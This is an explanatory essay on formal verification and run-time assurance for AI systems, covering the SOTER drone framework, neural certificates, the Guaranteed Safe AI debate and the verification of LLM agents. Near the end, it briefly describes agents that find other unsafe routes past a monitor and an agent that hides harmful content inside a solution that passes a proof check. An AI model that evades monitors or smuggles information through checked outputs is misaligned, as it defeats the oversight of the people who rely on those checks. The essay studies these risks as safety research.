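An engineer can limit the harm done by a learned component that still has faults. One way is to compute a safety envelope, a set of states within which the system can still avoid danger, and let the learning algorithm adjust the controller only inside it. For a vehicle approaching a wall at speed v with a maximum braking deceleration of a, the envelope contains the distances greater than v²/(2a). The algorithm can experiment at those distances, but the vehicle must brake at full strength once the distance falls to v²/(2a).

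The Simplex method uses a similar idea while the system runs. It combines an unverified, high-performance main controller, a slower backup controller that engineers have proved safe, and a decision module that chooses between them. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry consider such run-time assurance especially important for AI because designers will never have proofs for every environment.

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) is a programming framework for robots built on this scheme. The decision module runs at a fixed interval, Δ. While the main controller flies a drone, the module works out every state the drone could reach within 2Δ under any possible commands. If any of those states is unsafe, the backup takes over. The module returns control to the main controller when the drone reaches a smaller, safer region, from which no commands could make it unsafe within 2Δ.

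The factor of two allows for the time between checks. If the drone is certain to remain safe for 2Δ, at the next check, Δ later, it still has at least Δ of guaranteed safety, which is enough time for the backup to act. In one of the paper's code examples, Δ is 150 milliseconds, so the module looks 300 milliseconds ahead. With a longer interval, the module would have to switch to the backup further from obstacles, and the slow backup would fly the drone more of the time.

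Desai and colleagues proved that a drone that starts safe stays safe under this scheme. The proof assumes that the backup can keep the drone safe indefinitely from any safe state, and that the controllers run at least once every Δ. The main controller only has to issue commands from a known set, so it can be a neural network or a buggy third-party program. They also proved that a system combining several such modules preserves all their safety properties if each module preserves its own and no two control the same output.

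### What happened to the drones

The test case was a drone patrolling a small simulated city. It had separate modules for flight control, route planning and the battery. The battery module lands the drone when the worst possible consumption over 2Δ could leave too little charge to descend from its maximum height. The researchers deliberately gave the planning module bugs that could produce routes through obstacles.

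On a course between four points, the main flight controller alone took 10 seconds on average but could hit obstacles. The backup alone took 24 seconds, and the two together took 14. The researchers also ran the software on a real drone, but their largest test was a simulation in which the drone flew about 1,500 kilometres over 104 hours. The main controllers were in control more than 96% of the time, and a backup took over and avoided a potential failure 109 times.

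There were also 34 crashes, about one every three hours. In each case the decision module had correctly switched to the backup, but the computer had not run it in time. The experiments used an ordinary operating system, which does not guarantee when a program will run, so the proof's timing assumption did not hold. Desai and colleagues expected a real-time operating system to prevent these crashes, but they had not yet tried one.

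The other assumptions are harder to satisfy outside the laboratory. They were that all obstacles stood still and appeared on a map the drone already had, that there was no wind, and that the software estimating the drone's position was trustworthy. In the braking and taxiing examples, the untrustworthy part is the perception network, which supplies the information a decision module would need. If the network misses a pedestrian, nothing prompts a module that relies on it to switch. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry acknowledged in 2022 that existing methods either covered only particular classes of systems or required engineers to design the monitors and fallback strategies by hand.

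### Results that come with a certificate

A backup controller is useful only if someone can prove that it is safe, and finding the proof is often the hardest step. Seshia, Clark Barrett of Stanford and Thomas Henzinger of the Institute of Science and Technology Austria have since developed a way for a learning algorithm to find it. *Certificates in AI* (Barrett, Henzinger and Seshia, 2026) describes certifiable machine learning, in which an AI system produces a result together with a certificate that others can check before they trust the result.

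A Lyapunov function is a certificate that a system will settle down. It assigns each state a number that is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and always falling as the system moves. One example of such a system is a weight on a spring with friction, where x is the weight's distance from rest and v is its velocity. In suitable units, x changes at the rate v, and v changes at the rate −x − v.

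A natural candidate is the energy-like quantity x² + v². It changes at the rate −2v², which is zero whenever the weight pauses at the end of a swing, so it fails the test. A better choice is

V = 3x² + 2xv + 2v².

V equals (x + v)² + 2x² + v², so it is positive except when x and v are both zero. Its rate of change is (6x + 2v)v + (2x + 4v)(−x − v), which simplifies to −2x² − 2v² and is negative except at that same point. The weight must therefore settle, whatever its starting position and speed.

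Finding V means searching through all the functions one might try, but checking it takes only a few lines of algebra, without following the weight through time. The check doesn't depend on where V came from, so even an unreliable program can propose it, which makes this a suitable job for a neural network. Giacobbe's method in *Neural certificates* (2025) starts from the same difference in difficulty. It trains networks on simulated runs to represent certificates, then validates them with symbolic reasoning.

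Henzinger (2023), in *From Formal Methods for Continuous Systems to the Safety of Neural Network*, described how a system can learn a controller and its certificate together. The learner proposes both, and a verifier looks for states where the certificate's conditions fail and returns any it finds to the learner. This is the 2022 agenda's inductive synthesis, but a successful loop also ends in a proof. The learner supplies the certificate, which in the agenda came from some verifiers along with a "yes" answer, so the verifier has the easier job of checking it.

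The approach already works well on some conventional verification problems. *Neural model checking* describes a method that trains neural networks to represent proof certificates for hardware designs, then formally checks the certificates. The method outperformed the leading academic and commercial model checkers on a set of standard designs. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), a language model proposes the certificates, and an SMT solver or the proof checker Lean verifies them.

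A certificate, like any proof, holds only for the modelled system. For an aircraft that steers by camera, the model would have to include how the scene produces the image and how the network responds to that image.

Checking can also require a lot of computation, because the conditions must hold at every state and both the controller and the certificate may be large networks. In *Formal verification of neural certificates done dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) move part of the checking to run time. Their monitor checks the certificate only around the system's current state and over a limited period ahead. This is much weaker than a proof for all states, but it can give a warning while there is still time to switch to a backup.

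## The article's reception and the dispute over formal methods for AI safety

Jeannette Wing, who had spoken at the 2016 public meeting and later moved to Columbia University, was an early user of the group's ideas. In *Trustworthy AI*, Wing (2020) wrote the verification problem as E, M ⊨ P, using the agenda's three inputs but with M for the system and P for the property. Wing referred readers to a 2018 paper by Seshia and others, rather than to the white paper, on the difficulty of specifying a car that contains a neural network. The magazine version of *Trustworthy AI* also called the VerifAI toolkit state of the art. The 2022 article in turn uses Wing's list of properties that AI systems should have, such as fairness and privacy.

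Wing also proposed a second formula, D, M ⊨ P, for checking a learned model by itself. D describes the data, including data the model has not yet processed. A traditional proof covers all inputs, but nobody expects a classifier to work on every possible distribution of data, so D has to specify which distributions the proof covers. For example, a recruiting tool should be fair to future applicants who resemble the present ones, which requires a definition of "resemble". Wing noted that this approach can be circular, because the assumptions in D may be the same ones used to build the model. One solution is to test D separately with statistical tools.

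Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry instead put assumptions about data into the environment model E. This makes little difference for a self-driving car, because its images come from the roads that E describes. A recruiting tool has no comparable physical environment to simulate, and most of the difficulty lies in describing future applicants.

### From verified AI to guaranteed safety

The agenda's closest successor is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper whose 17 authors include Seshia, Wing and Clark Barrett. It lists the 2022 article as one of seven central examples of the family of approaches it defines. It adopts the article's advice to specify the whole system, and its discussion of verifiers refers readers to the article's 15 principles. It describes these as principles for "providing provable guarantees of safety", which is stronger than the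 article's wording. Because Seshia is a core author, the paper is more a continuation of the agenda than an outside assessment of it.

| | "Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence" | Guaranteed Safe AI |
|---|---|---|
| Object of the check | The system S, with its learned components | An AI system, or its outputs before they take effect |
| Surroundings | Environment model E | World model of all future effects that matter to the specification |
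| Requirement | Φ, such as a safe distance | Safety specification that encodes how much risk society accepts |
| Result | Yes or no, often with a counterexample; also searches that prove nothing | Proof, bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate that converges on one |
| Main examples | Cars, aircraft and robots | From translating computer code to stabilising the climate |
| Place among other methods | One approach among several | Necessary, according to the abstract; part of a portfolio, according to the conclusion |

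The newer programme requires much more of the world model. An engineer following the 2022 article can verify a car in a stated set of scenarios and monitor whether it has left them. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitors and backup systems, and their driving example uses stated scenarios. But they want the method to work for AI that is more intelligent than people and could have relevant effects almost anywhere.

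They also rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read. Strong guarantees need level 8 or higher. Level 4 is an automated search that uses earlier results to choose new tests, which is roughly what VerifAI does. The proof behind the SOTER drone software would rank around level 9, given its assumptions. Most of the experiments on the group's braking and taxiing systems therefore fall well short of a strong guarantee by the newer programme's standard.

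### Whether the model is right

Zac Hatfield-Dodds and Andrew Dickson criticized these later proposals, not the 2022 article. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing library with about a million users. He likes formal verification but thinks many papers on it claim too much. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, his main objection is that developers who prove a system safe relative to a world model must still show that the model matches the world: "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit".

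The earlier braking calculation shows how this can happen. In that example, a car at 20 m/s stopped 2 metres short of an obstacle detected at 31 metres, because its brakes slowed it at 8 m/s². If the road is wet and the brakes slow the car at only 4 m/s², it still covers 4 metres before braking, but then needs 50 metres to stop instead of 25, and it hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s. The proof contains no mistake, but it assumed a deceleration of 8 m/s², which was wrong for that road. A commenter on *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, an online essay, raised the same case against a set of formal driving rules.

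Nora Ammann, who helped coordinate the 2024 paper, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, it might represent a temperature only as below 50 degrees. If a model allows for everything that can really happen, and some things that can't, a proof about the model also holds in the world. Formal methods researchers call such a model a sound overapproximation.

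For the car, the model could allow any braking deceleration from 2 to 8 m/s². The proof then covers icy roads, but the detector must report obstacles at 106 metres. With a range of only 31 metres, the car would have to drive at about 10 m/s everywhere, even on dry roads. Widening the model further makes the guarantee safer but the car less useful, until the model allows so much that no controller can pass. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry had warned about this extreme, where unrestricted traffic models produce endless spurious crashes. So the reply works only where engineers can find a model that covers real conditions without making the system impractical.

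Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest that the guarantee account for the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 1 in 10,000 and one step per second, this lower bound is 90% after 1,000 seconds but 37% after 10,000 seconds, which is less than three hours. The actual probability of safety may be higher, since a wrong model need not lead to an accident. A proof can't supply ε, so someone still has to establish it separately.

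Ammann's other defence was run-time monitoring, which can catch a model going wrong and hand over to a backup. In a comment on her reply, Hatfield-Dodds called such monitoring an excellent idea but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". But the guarantee in the 2022 agenda holds only while stated assumptions hold, so a monitor is still needed to check them. For example, a car that can measure its grip on the road can drive faster when the road is dry and slow down when it isn't. Hatfield-Dodds's doubt that anyone can build useful, sound models of more complicated settings is harder to answer. He called the programme "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this unfair, because the paper was less than a year old and funded projects were under way.

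### How much of the world anyone can model

Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* objects on grounds of scale. It argues that strong guarantees against the most important AI threats will not be available soon, because those threats involve human bodies, minds and societies. Dickson used the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, as a comparison. Engineers had used a formal tool to check that the rover's onboard software would not fail because of internal bugs. By one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of a Mars mission failing, and the tool offered no guarantee about the rest.

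His main example was a machine that makes DNA to order. He argued that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating it inside a whole human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of simulated time in one very simple cell of 2 billion atoms. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. The starting data would also be missing, since a multi-year project at Google had mapped only about a millionth of one brain.

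Ammann answered that a guarantee doesn't require predicting the whole illness. To show that a virus cannot infect people, she said, one could model how each of its proteins interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, within a tiny patch of membrane. If none of these interactions lets the virus in, it is harmless in this respect. She acknowledged that the test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and that the wider defence system she bases on it is beyond current capabilities.

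Steve Omohundro, one of the 2024 paper's 17 authors, narrowed the task further in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine can't make anything else. Engineers can state that property exactly. The board makes the biological judgement, which the proof doesn't cover, and the list excludes every useful sequence the board hasn't yet examined.

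One commenter accused Dickson of attacking a straw man, since the 2024 paper mentions machines that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. But the paper also gives the example of an AI that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit. Dickson was therefore answering a real proposal, which was more ambitious than the one his opponents defended. He was less fair in suggesting that advocates mostly want failure rates of zero, because Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly accept bounds on probability.

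Omohundro also argued that proofs are needed because powerful AI systems will find and exploit any weakness, so a complex system without a proof of safety is probably unsafe. If he is right, proofs would be very valuable, but they would be no easier to obtain. Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates talk about well-understood, closed domains when the question is feasibility and about general AI when the question is importance. Ammann's list of suitable uses, which includes electrical grids and supply chains, lends that complaint some support, though she did not claim that the approach would solve all of AI risk.

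### Which objections reach the 2022 article

The mismatch between model and world affects every use of formal verification, including Verified AI. Seshia and colleagues had already acknowledged this in 2017, when they wrote that it may be impossible even to define all the variables in a city's rush-hour traffic, let alone all its possible behaviour. The 2022 article says there will "always be environments in which we do not have a provable guarantee". Dickson calls the article an "excellent paper" and cites its account of uncertainty to support his own case.

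Critics can still challenge the remedy proposed in "Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence", which is to extract assumptions that a car can check as it drives. By the article's own account, this had worked only in simple cases. If the method doesn't work in ordinary traffic, engineers following the agenda will still have better tests and backup controllers, but few guarantees about complete cars.

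Hatfield-Dodds also objected that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large to verify, and that proofs which treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers are irrelevant. The size argument has some force against the agenda, since the largest network in the 2026 verification competition had 138 million parameters and the properties were narrow. It is weaker against Guaranteed Safe AI, whose defenders propose to leave the large model unverified. The model would submit a proof with each solution, and a small "gatekeeper" program would check the proof before the solution was used.

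His third argument is against proposals to build verified software tools in place of generally capable AI. He expects machine learning to outcompete such tools, and he points out that a simple loop can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly querying it for the next action. This argument doesn't apply to Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, who never proposed such a replacement. They also don't claim that their approach is necessary, so objections to that claim don't apply to them either.

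### Language models and agents

The agenda is hard to apply to conversation. Seshia and colleagues wrote in 2017 that specifying a learned component may be impossible "if the task involves a version of the Turing test", in which a machine tries to pass as human. They proposed specifying the whole system instead, but this doesn't help much with a chatbot, because the harm from its text depends on who reads it and what they do next. Dickson notes that a reply could end up in a political speech or in an email to anyone in the world. Ammann agrees that Guaranteed Safe AI is a poor fit for chatbots.

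Formal rules are easier to write for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools, for instance to change a booking or move money. Each call is a definite event, so an engineer can write rules about the order of calls, such as "never change a booking before checking the customer's identity". Such a rule can serve the same purpose as the distance d(t) in the car example. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem in these terms, as checking whether a plan π, a sequence of actions, satisfies φ, a safety property written in temporal logic.

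Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and concluded that specification is the bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models translated task descriptions into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, and only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. Wrong translations are often still well formed, so a verifier will accept them. If safety rules were translated as poorly, even a perfect verifier would check the wrong rule about two times in three. The review covers studies up to May 2026, and newer models may do better.

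Run-time monitoring, which the 2022 article emphasizes, is the most mature way of enforcing rules on agents. In one study of household agents, it reduced unsafe actions by 65%. But its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches of a plan, and blocking bad steps doesn't necessarily produce a good result. In a study of agents that handle transactions, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues call this the "verifier tax".

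The SOTER drone did better because its backup controller could also fly the course, only more slowly. A monitor that blocks a payment has no backup agent that is proved safe and can finish the job. Until someone builds one, run-time assurance applies only partly to agents.

These figures are provisional. Dantas and colleagues gave seven of their nine main claims the lowest grade for certainty, since each rests on one or two studies in narrow domains. They found no method that was sound, complete, scalable and faithful to the meaning of the requirement and that also kept the agent useful.

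An agent could also hide something harmful in a solution that passes the check. To prevent this, Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is the only one that meets the specification. The AI can then only give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. One commenter asked how much valuable work would qualify. Few tasks have a single right answer, and if 1,024 answers are acceptable, the choice among them can convey 10 bits each time. Ammann would accept a cap on the number of bits where uniqueness is too strict.

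### Cheap proofs and the right theorem

Omohundro expected AI to make proofs easier to produce, and for ordinary software this has started to happen. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu et al., 2026) describes OSS-Verify, a project by Anthropic and the company Theorem in which Claude writes the proofs. People needed about twenty person-years to verify seL4, a small operating-system kernel. OSS-Verify has covered 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries and found hundreds of bugs. A typical proof runs to about 600,000 lines, but nobody has to read it, because the proof checker Rocq verifies every step.

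The project also avoids writing specifications by hand. Many libraries come with a fuzz harness, a short program that feeds them random data to provoke crashes. OSS-Verify turns each harness into a theorem that the harness never crashes on inputs below 64 megabytes. If Claude finds a real bug, it repairs the library and proves the theorem for the new version.

Lim and colleagues use a small example to show how such a theorem can be true and still miss a bug. A library lets a program open a block of data, read from it in pieces and close it. The read function should limit each request to the bytes that remain, but it mistakenly uses the block's total size as the limit. The harness reads only once, from the beginning, where the two amounts are the same, so the proof succeeds. But if a program reads 40 bytes from a 64-byte block and then asks for 40 more, only 24 remain, and the function reads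 16 bytes past the end.

In the agenda's terms, S and Φ were fine but E was too narrow, because it contained only programs that read once. Calling the functions in random order would make E too wide, because it would then include programs that read before opening anything, and the resulting crashes would be the caller's fault. Lim and colleagues propose "verification harnesses" that allow every legal sequence of calls and no others, so a proof covers every program that uses the library correctly.

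They had AI agents write these harnesses too. One agent extracted the rules of use from the code and documentation, others wrote the harness and expressed the rules about call order in temporal logic, and a last stage reconciled the two. People then checked the results by hand. The team released harnesses for 29 libraries as challenges for AI provers, since proofs about arbitrarily long sequences of calls are harder than proofs about one fixed sequence.

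Dickson had predicted that AI would help much more with proving than with modelling and specification. Lim and colleagues likewise conclude that the bottleneck has moved from proving to deciding what to prove. But their agents did draft usable specifications, so Dickson was probably too pessimistic about software. The agents could do this because a library's code and documentation largely determine which calls are legal. For traffic, they would have to learn from observation what pedestrians and drivers do, and no proof checker can detect whether they have left something out.
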